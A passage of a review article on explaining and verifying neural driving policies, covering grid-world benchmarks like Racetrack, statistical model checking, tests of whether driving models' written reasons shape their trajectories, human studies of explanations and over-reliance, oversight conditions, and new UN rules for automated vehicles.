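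Rachum and colleagues measured this tendency with six scenes in which moving left, moving right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later. Their measure is the average probability that the policy repeats the fatal action. They acknowledge picking the scenes by hand, and with only six, a policy could learn to avoid these crashes and still cause others.

Choosing the scenes is the main difficulty with this approach, as *BXRL* acknowledges. A measure of overtaking based on a car 20 metres ahead would give a low score to a policy that overtakes just as often but pulls out at 10 metres. A policy may also never reach some of the scenes, and its choices in those are arbitrary. And a manoeuvre such as overtaking takes several actions in sequence, so its measure has to combine several scenes.

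*BXRL* describes how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure. The first would trace the behaviour to the training examples that strengthened it, the second would divide it among the inputs using Shapley values, and the third would find the smallest policy change that brings the measure to a chosen level. The third might find that collisions would fall if the policy slowed down instead of speeding up when the nearest vehicle is close, which an experimenter could test in HighJax by moving that vehicle. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented any of the three, so neither HighJax nor Racetrack has yet shown whether an explanation method produces true explanations.

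## Whether small-world results carry over to realistic driving systems

Racetrack helps to explain driving networks only if some of what researchers learn from it also holds for cars in traffic. Baier and colleagues admit that it is "in itself a toy example" and very far from real automated driving, but defend it as the first step of their bottom-up approach. The opposing view is that success in a toy world leaves a method's practical usefulness unknown. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, preferred recorded drives even to CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, because of a "pronounced sim-to-real gap". That objection would apply much more strongly to Racetrack's grid.

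Undoing simplifications one at a time is also risky, because they interact. Ice that is a minor problem on an empty road becomes a serious one when a lorry is coming the other way. A network could pass separate tests with ice and with traffic, then crash when it encounters both together.

### The seven simplifications

Baier and colleagues list seven simplifications to undo. They were already working on the first three in 2020, and their group has since made progress on others.

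| Simplification | How far researchers have undone it |
|---|---|
| No fuel or other resources | Tanks of different sizes, and engines with different speeds and accelerations |
| Constant road and weather | Tarmac, sand, ice and broken road |
| No traffic | Several lanes in one direction, later also oncoming cars and junctions |
| Coarse grid | Finer grids, with up to almost 150 million states |
| Motion in steps | Not undone in Racetrack |
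| Bird's-eye view | A limited view around the car |
| Complete information | Undone only in that the car cannot see beyond its view |

Lanechange introduced traffic and the limited view. In it, a car overtakes slower vehicles on a road with several lanes. Baier and colleagues also began searching it for traffic situations that are safe in themselves but in which the network causes a crash.

In 2025 Gros and colleagues combined several of these features in a world called ProcGrid Traffic Gym. A program builds each map from nine-cell-wide tiles, such as bends and junctions, and adds difficult surfaces. Ice can make the car slide in a random direction, sand can stop it, and broken road can damage the tyres and limit the car to one cell per step for the rest of the drive. A route-finding program chooses the streets, and the network only has to follow them without an accident.

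Every training episode uses a new map, which removes much of the confusion between walls and places in the corridor example. The other cars are still very simple. They keep to the right, always move one cell per step, and turn at random, so they never react to the car.

Traffic also makes exact answers much harder to compute. On a map with 500 free cells, five other cars could be in up to 500⁵ arrangements, or about 31 trillion. A program can't work through all of them to find the lowest achievable risk, so whether a crash was avoidable becomes a matter of judgement.

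Gros and colleagues tested whether people can make such judgements using their visualisation, which marks where crashes and near-crashes happened. They gave half of their 68 student participants the full program and the other half plain pictures of the drives. Participants first classified seven situations, for example as an unavoidable accident or a lucky escape. The group with the full program did better on six of the seven, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

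Participants then had 30 minutes to find an example of each class themselves and explain it. The group with the full program gave about 15% more correct answers. About 90% of these came with a correct explanation, 22% more than in the other group. These differences were significant. Two experts marked the answers, but the paper classifies one of its own examples both as an unavoidable accident and as an accident caused by noise. The participants were also students, while the program is meant for specialists who approve or reject a policy.

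### Finer grids

The group has published a large scaling study for only one of the seven, finer grids. In 2022 Gros and colleagues divided the Barto-big map into smaller and smaller cells, trained networks on each version and ran DSMC from every cell. This took 158,377 processing hours, or 18 years on one processor.

The time to measure one cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map. Drives got longer, but the number of drives needed for each estimate hardly changed. Total computing time grew faster because a finer map also has more cells, though different computers can measure them in parallel.

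The network's training affected the difficulty of the analysis more than the size of the map did. A barely trained network nearly always crashes and a well-trained one nearly always arrives, so a few drives are enough to measure either. Half-trained networks were the hardest to analyse because their drives ended in different ways. In one comparison, the weaker of two networks was quicker to measure near the start line, where it hardly ever reached the goal. In the first bend, where some of its drives succeeded, it took longer to measure than the better network, sometimes ten times as long or more.

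This pattern depends on the fixed error of 0.01, which is too large for a car that rarely crashes. If the error instead has to be at most a fraction r of the crash probability q, the usual approximation for the number of drives becomes

n ≈ 1.96² × (1 − q) / (q × r²).

With r = 10%, measuring a network that crashes half the time takes about 384 drives, and measuring one that crashes once in a thousand drives takes about 384,000. By this standard, the better a network drives, the more drives it takes to measure, and a network fit for the road would take even more than these.

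Gros and colleagues also left questions about network size and type for future work. They single out networks that process images, which their version of DSMC could not test without an extra program to draw an image of each state.

### DSMC without a formal model

A more basic obstacle was that DSMC needed a formal, executable model of the problem (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*), and most simulators don't have one. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement.

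Their program works with any simulation that follows Gymnasium, a standard interface between networks and simulated worlds. The simulation needs only one command that starts a new run and another that carries out an action and returns the next observation, a reward and whether the run has ended. Many existing simulations qualify, including video games with image inputs and robots that move continuously. A detailed driving simulator would qualify too if it offered these commands.

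Gros and colleagues used the program to check the usual way of reporting performance, which is by the rewards a network collects during training. They paused training at each step, measured the network in separate runs, and repeated this on several tasks, including Racetrack and a simulated running robot. The training curve mostly lay outside the measurement's confidence interval. On Racetrack, the network at the peak of the training curve was also substantially worse than the best one. They found cases where the curve was accurate, but only after looking for them. So one lesson from Racetrack, that learning curves are unreliable, also holds for a simulated robot with continuous motion.

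*PyDSMC* also warns about the confidence intervals that most researchers use. The standard formula is

X̂ ± z × s / √k,

where X̂ is the share of runs that crashed, s is the standard deviation of the results, k is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a car completes 100 runs without a crash, s is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 0. Yet a car that crashes once in a hundred runs has a 37% chance of such a record. The program offers sound methods that avoid this error, though they usually need more runs.

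Without a formal model, an engineer can still measure her network's crash probability in a black-box simulator, but she can't calculate the lowest risk that any policy could achieve there. She therefore can't tell how much of the risk comes from the network's decisions and how much from conditions such as a slippery road.

### Changing what a driving model writes

Other researchers started with realistic driving systems, using models that output written reasons along with a trajectory. The researchers change the text or the scene and measure the effect on the trajectory.

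Song and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each model could receive images, the car's recent motion and its route, and could write reasons before planning. The researchers removed some of these, and in one test replaced the decision in the finished text with an incompatible one from another scene. They scored the plans by comparing them with what the human driver did over the next three seconds.

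| What the model used | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with written reasons | 92.56 |
| The same, without reasons | 92.58 |
| Motion and route only, without images or reasons | 92.92 |
| Images and reasons, without motion or route | 54.56 |
| Everything, with the decision in the text replaced | 92.39 |

A driving model without visual input did as well as one that used visual input and reasoning. Song and colleagues conclude that the written reasons are a by-product of training and that the plan mostly continues the car's recent motion. Rewarding accurate plans during training did not change this.

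A score can miss the effect of a model's reasons, though. Over three seconds, continuing as before is usually close to what a human driver does, so even a model that used its reasons well would have little room to improve. Another of their tests is more convincing because it measures the trajectory directly. They gave a model a false sideways speed equal to 10% of its real speed, and the end of its path moved by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the sideways part of its recent motion, the model reversed its planned turn in every sample they inspected, while its text still gave correct reasons for the original turn. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, also followed the false speed, although its path moved by only 2.55 metres.

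### Existing models and a control for wording

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, from October 2026, applies such tests to four models built by other groups. It criticises Song and colleagues for comparing differently trained models instead of editing the text of a single model. This criticism is fair for most of their comparisons, but they did edit a single model's text when they replaced the decision.

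The newer study adds a useful control. A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = movement of the trajectory after the edit − movement after a paraphrase.

The table gives average movements in metres. The last column gives the movement when the researchers blanked the camera images, and it needs no such subtraction.

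| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-1.5 clearly responded to the content, and it also moved by 0.48 and 0.60 metres after two other edits that changed the decision. The researchers call the link weak because even the largest effect was only a fifth of that from blanking the cameras. But that comparison is harsh, since a car that nudges left instead of right within its lane should not move far.

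According to the study, the two Alpamayo models share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after supervised training. Alpamayo-R1 hardly responded to the two other edits (0.07 and 0.10 metres), so the extra training may have made Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory depend more on the text.

The study then compared the direction given in each unedited text with the side where the trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

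These figures may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. The test uses only the path's endpoint, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart on the first dataset, which suggests that many were real turns, and turns are easier to classify.

Even so, the results separate two things people expect of an explanation, that it describes the car's path correctly and that it helps produce that path. AutoVLA's text usually describes the direction correctly, but rewriting it has little effect on the trajectory, so something else probably determines both. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on the trajectory but is a poor guide to its direction. Accurate text would be more useful to a passenger who wants to know where the car is going, while an engineer who wants to know what produced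 the path needs text that influences it.

The researchers also erased objects from the camera images, such as a stopped truck cited in the model's original reasons. The new text never described the erased object as still present or relevant, which is good evidence that the reasons depend on the scene. But the trajectory did not always follow the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same. The study does not count how often this fault occurred.

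### Questions about causes

Question-and-answer tests approach the problem less directly. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which has 20,498 questions in 17 settings, including damaged images and no images at all. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), DriveBench's main finding is that models often give plausible answers without proper support from the image. In one set of questions about the car's behaviour, "going straight" is correct about 78.6% of the time, so a model can score well without seeing the road. The general test in the tort-law experiment similarly failed to reveal a missing condition.

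In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ask which objects in a scene affect the car. A green light may be the reason it drives on, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only if she stepped into the road, and a parked van may not matter. Their test has 7,285 questions and 1,000 trajectories for altered versions of the scenes.

The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score about 46%, given the mix of question types, and four models scored below that. The driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built from, so training them to drive seems to have made them worse at answering these questions.

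Chembu and colleagues found no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its trajectories. But they tested only 13 models, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and they could have missed a moderate one. The correct answers are also less certain than in a grid world, because an AI model drafted the descriptions of what affects what, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them.

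### A reply from the developers' side

NVIDIA had already acknowledged that Alpamayo's text could contradict its trajectory. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at NVIDIA Research, go further. They distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action, and accept that a model can have the first without the second.

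For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the texts Alpamayo generated before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

Foutter and colleagues' remedy is a second network, Pinocchio, that rewards consistent texts during training. It checks five links, among them whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. If R is 1 for a consistent link and 0 for an inconsistent one, the ideal measure is

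F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so a single inconsistent link reduces it to zero. Training with this reward raised their faithfulness measure by 4% over training that only matched text to action, and by 18% over training on trajectory error alone.

Consistency is a weak test of faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, because the trajectory may still not depend on the text. Their other result is therefore more important: on artificially altered scenes, such as a road blocked by a fallen tree, the new model was 1.6 times as responsive to the change as a leading existing model. This shows that its behaviour depends more on the scene, but only editing its text would show whether the text contributes to that.

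### What carries over from the small worlds

The test procedure carries over best, although each step becomes harder. In the corridor, a tester could try all 63 cases and be sure that only the wall had moved. To erase a vehicle from a video, the October 2026 study needed people to correct the vehicle's outline in the images, and it discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glow of a tail light. Researchers who work with small worlds could in turn borrow the idea of a paraphrase, a change that should make no difference. In Racetrack, this could be moving a wall far behind the car.

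Similar failures also occur in small worlds and realistic driving models. The place-based network in the corridor braked correctly without responding to the wall, and Song and colleagues' models planned well without responding to the road. In both cases, ordinary tests missed the fault and an intervention revealed it. But researchers found these faults separately, so the small-world result suggests what to look for but does not predict which driving models have the fault. Running the same explanation method in Racetrack and in a realistic driving model would directly test whether a method that fails in one also fails in the other, but none of these studies did so.

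Crash probabilities don't carry over. Let q̂ be the estimate from simulation, q_sim the true probability in the simulator and q_road the probability on the road. Then

|q_road − q̂| ≤ |q_road − q_sim| + |q_sim − q̂|.

More runs reduce only the last term. The other term can be large even if the simulator is nearly right at every step. If the simulator's probability for any set of next outcomes is off by at most η, the crash probability over T steps can still be wrong by up to 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ. For a 30-second drive with ten decisions a second and η = 0.001, that is 0.26. In practice the errors may partly cancel out, but the 0.01 that DSMC guarantees doesn't cover them.

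Proofs have the same limit. The proofs for Racetrack assumed that accelerations never fail close to a wall, but on a real road, a patch of ice near a barrier would break that assumption.

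## Whether people with an explanation decide better

An explanation can accurately describe the driving network and still not help the person who receives it. That person may misread it, ignore it or get it too late. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations improve their decisions, and the answer depends on how the experimenters define a better decision.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

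| Outcome | How to measure it | Who needs it for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Liking or trust | Ratings after a ride or a video | Nobody directly, though people who distrust a safe car may drive themselves instead |
| Ability to predict the system | Asking what the car will do in a new scene | The engineer, who has to foresee faults, and the safety driver, who has to be ready for them |
| Reliance that matches reliability | Counting how often people accept wrong decisions and reject right ones | Anyone who approves or rejects a policy, and passengers deciding whether to get in or call for help |
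| Timely intervention | Seconds until the person brakes or steers, and whether that prevents a crash | The safety driver, and any driver who must be ready to take over |

These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Omeiza and colleagues describe trust as calibrated when it reflects what the car can do. People who trust a good system too little leave it unused, and people who trust a system too much use it where it doesn't work. A study that treats higher trust as success would therefore count a good explanation as a failure if it lowered trust in a poor car.

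Researchers do group accurate judgement and trust together as benefits of explanation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) concludes that well-designed explanations helped drivers orient themselves in an unexpected situation and judge the vehicle's behaviour accurately, and that this led to higher trust and acceptance. Unlike accurate judgement, higher trust is a benefit only if the car drives well enough to justify it. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) calls it surprising that explanations have not always made people trust automated vehicles more or prefer them, but some of the explanations may have given people reasons to doubt the vehicles.

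### Experts who judge a policy

Groß and colleagues tested their visualisation program for Racetrack on 20 people who already knew about MDPs, policies and neural network training. The program draws a small symbol, or glyph, for each position and velocity of the car. The simplest glyph is a drop that points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. The most detailed, the Q-Glyph, has eight spikes for the eight directions and a ring for leaving the velocity unchanged. Their size and colour show how much reward the network predicts for each action.

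The network picks the action with the highest of these numbers, so the Q-Glyph is faithful to that last step. Unlike a map of crash probabilities, it also shows whether the safe action's number was well above the next highest or only slightly above it. But the estimates can be far off. Some fell below −1,500, although no outcome in this version of the game can be worth less than −100. The program normally cuts such values off at −100, which hides how wrong they are, but users can switch to the full range.

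Participants correctly answered 84% of the multiple-choice questions about individual policies, such as where a policy was undecided. They also compared stages of training to find regions where extra training had made the policy worse. They classified 80% of the suggested regions correctly, and 95% of their answers were right when they searched for such regions themselves. More than half preferred the simplest glyph. Most of the 30% who preferred the Q-Glyph were more experienced participants.

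Groß and colleagues describe no comparison group, so these scores show that experts can use the program but not that they judge policies better with it. The participants might have done as well with a plain heat map. The later experiment with 68 students is better evidence because half of them had only plain pictures of the drives.

Another way to explain a policy is to show people examples of what it does. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) builds on an experiment in which 133 people recruited online watched clips of three networks playing the video game Pacman. One network had trained on the ordinary score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants first named the objects that mattered most to each network. Then they chose the better player from each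 pair of networks, with a small bonus for every correct answer.

Half of the participants saw clips from random moments of play. For the others, a program picked moments when the choice of action mattered most, according to

I(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action),

where Q is again the network's estimate of future reward. It also avoided picking several similar moments. For a car, random clips would mostly show an empty road, and this rule should favour moments such as a pedestrian stepping out. Half of each group also saw heat maps laid over the game.

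| Clips | Heat maps | Correct choices of the better player (out of 3) | Score for naming the important objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| Well chosen | No | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Well chosen | Yes | 2.13 | 2.55 |

Guessing would give 1.5 correct choices on average, so people who saw only random clips hardly did better than chance. Well-chosen clips helped significantly in three of the four comparisons, all except the choice of the better player when both groups had heat maps. Even with well-chosen clips, people picked the worse player about three times in ten, a high error rate for anyone who has to approve a policy.

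The heat maps made no statistically significant difference to either score. They may have helped people describe the networks' strategies in their own words, but that result could also be due to chance. Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. An accurate map can also mislead people about a network's quality. In pilot tests, some people thought a network was good because its highlighted areas were widely spread, when it had not yet learned what was important.

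These maps may also have been poor explanations. They changed when the experimenters replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, but they depended too little on the last layers, which select the action. Because a better method might have helped more, *Integrating Policy Summaries* replaces heat maps with reward decomposition, in which the network estimates different kinds of reward separately and adds them up to choose an action. For a car, the parts could be progress and collisions, and an engineer could see which one decided the action.

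### Messages to drivers

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) measured how people drove as well as how they felt. Participants used a driving simulator in which the car could brake by itself, and they heard a message before it did.

| Message | Effect on driving | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|
| What the car is doing ("The car is braking") | Poor performance | |
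| Why ("Obstacle ahead") | Better performance | Drivers preferred it |
| Both | Safest performance | More negative feelings |

A driver can feel the car braking without being told, but "obstacle ahead" gives her something to look for. That may be why messages that gave the reason for braking helped more than messages that only described it. People did not like the safest message best, so a company that chose by customer ratings would have picked a less safe one.

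Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports nearly the reverse from a simulator study with 39 people. Drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to road hazards. The two experiments used different messages and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. In both, though, drivers' preferences were a poor guide to what kept them safe.

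Much of the research on when to explain measures only preferences. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) studied the question on real roads in *What and When to Explain?*. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that an experimenter in that study played the part of the automated system, and that passengers preferred explanations in risky traffic to a continuous stream. It also cites Haspiel and colleagues, who found that drivers want an explanation before the car acts, not afterwards. The paper recommends alerting drivers when the automation takes over a decision, when conditions change substantially, when they have to take control and when a sensor fails.

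Showing explanations only in risky traffic is sensible for passengers, who mostly want reassurance. It is less suitable for a safety driver, because she has the least time to think about an explanation in risky traffic and can learn more from one shown in a quiet moment.

Explanations often accompany a takeover request, the signal that the driver must take control. Lee, Hong and colleagues, in *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations using multiple In-vehicle displays for takeover request*, write that researchers have suggested adding explanations to increase drivers' understanding and trust. We can't tell from understanding or trust whether drivers take over sooner or avoid more crashes. The online studies of CW-Net have the same limitation.

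### When the explanation is wrong and the driving is right

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when a car drives well but gives a wrong explanation. Their 232 participants, many of them students, watched videos from a driving simulator. Each person saw nine scenes three times each, with identical driving but different messages, both spoken and on the dashboard. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate message named the pedestrian, another named a cyclist instead, and the worst said the car was merging right for a cyclist.

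| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Wrong messages lowered people's opinion of the driving, even though the driving was the same. This can be a reasonable inference, though Kaufman and colleagues found it surprising. If the message comes from the computation that drives the car, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake next time. If the message comes from a separate commentary model that doesn't control the car, the error is much weaker evidence about the driving. Passengers can't tell which kind of message they are getting, so they don't know how much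 a wrong one should lower their opinion of the driving.

Confidence in the car's driving was also almost half a point lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash than for other wrong announcements. Whatever the message, fewer people wanted to rely on the car in scenes they considered more dangerous. But at a given level of danger, more were willing to rely on it where the driving was more difficult, perhaps because they doubted that they would do better.

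The errors were probably easy to notice because participants could see the pedestrian and watched the same scene with a correct message and two incorrect ones. A real passenger sees each scene once and may be looking at a phone. The outcomes are ratings and stated preferences, so we don't know how many participants would actually have taken the wheel.

### A convincing reason for a wrong decision

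The opposite case, in which the car gives a good-sounding reason for a mistake it is about to make, is more dangerous because the reason may persuade the safety driver not to intervene. Kaufman and colleagues could not observe this because the car always drove correctly in the scenes they analysed. They had removed three scenes in which the car was speeding, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly, but a study of over-reliance needs scenes like these.

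Average results can conceal the problem. In the invented example below, a safety driver supervises 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With convincing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions she overrides | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right decisions she overrides | 49 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Decisions she judges correctly | 941 | 974 |
| Wrong decisions that go ahead | 10 | 16 |

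With explanations, she trusts the car more, overrides it less and is right more often, but she also misses six more of its mistakes. She makes 39 fewer needless overrides, so the explanations are worth having only if a missed mistake is less than 6.5 times as bad as a needless override. That is unlikely if a missed mistake can mean hitting a cyclist, so researchers need to report the first two rows separately.

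An explanation can help a person judge a car's decisions only if it differs between right and wrong ones. If it sounds equally good for both, it can make the person more willing to accept the car's decisions, but it can't help them tell which are right. This is a particular worry for driving models that learn to give explanations from human annotators.

Kaufman and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. Among the work they review, Cabitza and colleagues found that non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. They attribute this to a halo effect, in which people assume that a system is correct without checking. The driving videos may differ because anyone can see whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A passenger can't see a forecast that a cyclist will swerve, so a false statement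 about the forecast is much harder to catch.

Specific messages make a car's errors easier to notice. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2023) describes an experiment in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, where some spoken explanations were vague enough to conceal details of the scene and others were specific enough to expose the car's mistakes. The experiment had 39 participants and also varied how accurately the car perceived its surroundings, according to *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022). This design is promising because the car's reliability changes, so researchers can check whether people's reliance on it changes to match. The experiment also shows how a company could protect trust in a poor perception system by keeping its messages vague.

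People can rely too much on a car even when it gives no explanation. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for looking and thinking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that this bias is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then rational to attend to other things. People can also become careless when nothing has gone wrong for a while. A safety driver is therefore more likely to miss any given mistake in a car that drives well than in one that drives badly, though the better car makes fewer mistakes.

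Some remedies have partly worked elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to think about a case for themselves before deciding. This partly countered the influence of the machine's answer but made people like the system less. Someone reviewing recorded drives can take this step, but a driver approaching a junction cannot. Training that includes deliberate system errors suits drivers better because it happens beforehand. *When2Talk* (2026) adds that telling people how uncertain a car is can help them judge its abilities. However, Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of both training and displaying confidence scores as inconsistent.

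### What fits into the available seconds

A driver who has to correct the car's mistake can use only as much explanation as the road leaves time for. Suppose the planner fails to brake for a stopped cyclist at distance d. At speed v, with a braking deceleration of a, the driver has to start braking within

t = (d − v² / 2a) / v.

The table assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and speech at 150 words a minute.

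| Speed | Distance to the cyclist | Time before braking must begin | Words spoken in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 1.2 s | 3 |
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 3.3 s | 8 |
| 110 km/h | 100 m | 1.1 s | 3 |

The driver also needs that time to understand the message, decide and move a foot to the pedal, so even fewer words fit. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds to say. "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road", one of the accurate messages in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, takes 2.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in that time. Reading is faster than listening, but it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

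An explanation of why the planner ignored the cyclist is useless to a driver who is 30 metres away from the cyclist. She needs to know that the car is not going to brake, and a tone can convey that. But the car can warn her only if another part of it has detected the planner's mistake, and that part could usually brake too. The driver is most needed when every part of the car has failed to detect the cyclist, and then she gets no warning and has to rely on her mental model of the car from earlier drives.

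An explanation can contribute to that model after the event. Körber and colleagues gave theirs 14 seconds after a takeover request, which reportedly improved drivers' awareness of the situation. The emergency is usually over by then, but the driver may handle the next one better.

### What effective oversight requires besides explanation

For Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

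- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what results from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

Explanations mainly serve epistemic access, a person's understanding of the system and its situation. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi may know that it is about to hit a cyclist, but she cannot intervene without a stop button. A button that responds too late gives her what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, an action that makes no real difference. Time pressure can also undermine causal power, the ability to change the outcome, so a safety driver with a working brake pedal but only half a second to use it may have no effective control.

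Self-control is a problem for remote supervisors too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. More explanations on her screen would not necessarily keep her attention. One alternative they mention, from research on classification, is to involve a person only when the machine can't narrow its answer to one option. On certain tasks, having people choose from the machine's shortlist made the combined decisions more accurate. This could work for a stationary car whose system can't determine whether to pass a parked lorry, but a car about to hit a cyclist has too little time, and its system may not be uncertain at all.

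Sterz and colleagues base the four conditions on argument, not experiments, and leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are still useful for checking a claim that a human supervisor makes a car safe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and research into job design. It proposes similar conditions and adds that oversight work should be motivating and feel meaningful.

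A duty to explain can discourage a person from intervening. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful decision stand if they think they could not justify the override. This applies to a safety driver who brakes on a vague suspicion, since she often can't say what alarmed her. A test company could reduce the pressure not to brake by also asking for reports on a random sample of the manoeuvres she allowed.

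## What approval bodies and accident investigators ask for

Approval bodies and accident investigators have weeks or months to study a driving decision, and they can demand records that a passenger or safety driver never sees. The main rules for driverless cars require an argument that the whole vehicle is safe enough and a record of what it did, rather than the heat maps, counterfactuals or concept values that these bodies and investigators could request.

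### An argument that the vehicle is safe

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice on identical rules because two treaties cover vehicles. The 1958 treaty lets manufacturers sell a vehicle built in one member country in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, which the US, Canada and China use, has no such arrangement. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

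Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in October 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put its entry into force about a month after the vote, but a UN official told AFP it would be January 2027. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) supports the later date, because on 30 July it still referred to the regulation as a draft and explained how countries could decline to apply it.

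Manufacturers' main duties are to run an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). According to WAM, the vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the rules as centred on a "safety case", a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car brakes in time for cyclists, support the claim with track tests and simulations, and argue that these cover the streets where the car will drive.

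A safety case can be an explanation in Bohlender and Köhl's sense, but it explains why the vehicle is safe, not why it made a particular decision. A manufacturer could build a good one from crash probabilities, backup systems and road tests without anyone knowing what the planner responds to. An explanation of the network becomes relevant if the safety argument relies on it. Suppose a company argues that its record in Phoenix should count in Boston because its planner responds to road users and not to familiar places. The authority would then need evidence that the planner does respond this way, such as tests in which engineers move the road users.

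The draft lets authorities demand such evidence by requiring demonstrations, audits or further testing, but it doesn't set a standard that the evidence has to meet. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a meeting record in which Japan's representative said that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but its results depend heavily on how hard the assessors question the safety case.

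The draft's requirements for driving concern behaviour. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Checking this requires a judgement about causes as well as a count of crashes. For the taxi that braked beside a cyclist, someone would have to decide whether the braking or the short gap behind the taxi caused the collision.

Only one of the requirements that Sidley quotes is about informing the user. It requires the system to give immediate feedback on whether an attempt to switch it on has worked. This feedback tells users what state the car is in but doesn't explain why the car behaves as it does.

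Countries will apply the rules differently. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member of the 1998 treaty follows its own process before adopting any of the text, and Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy it into law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority there assesses a safety case before sale. The EU approves vehicles in advance, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets the procedure for fully automated ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

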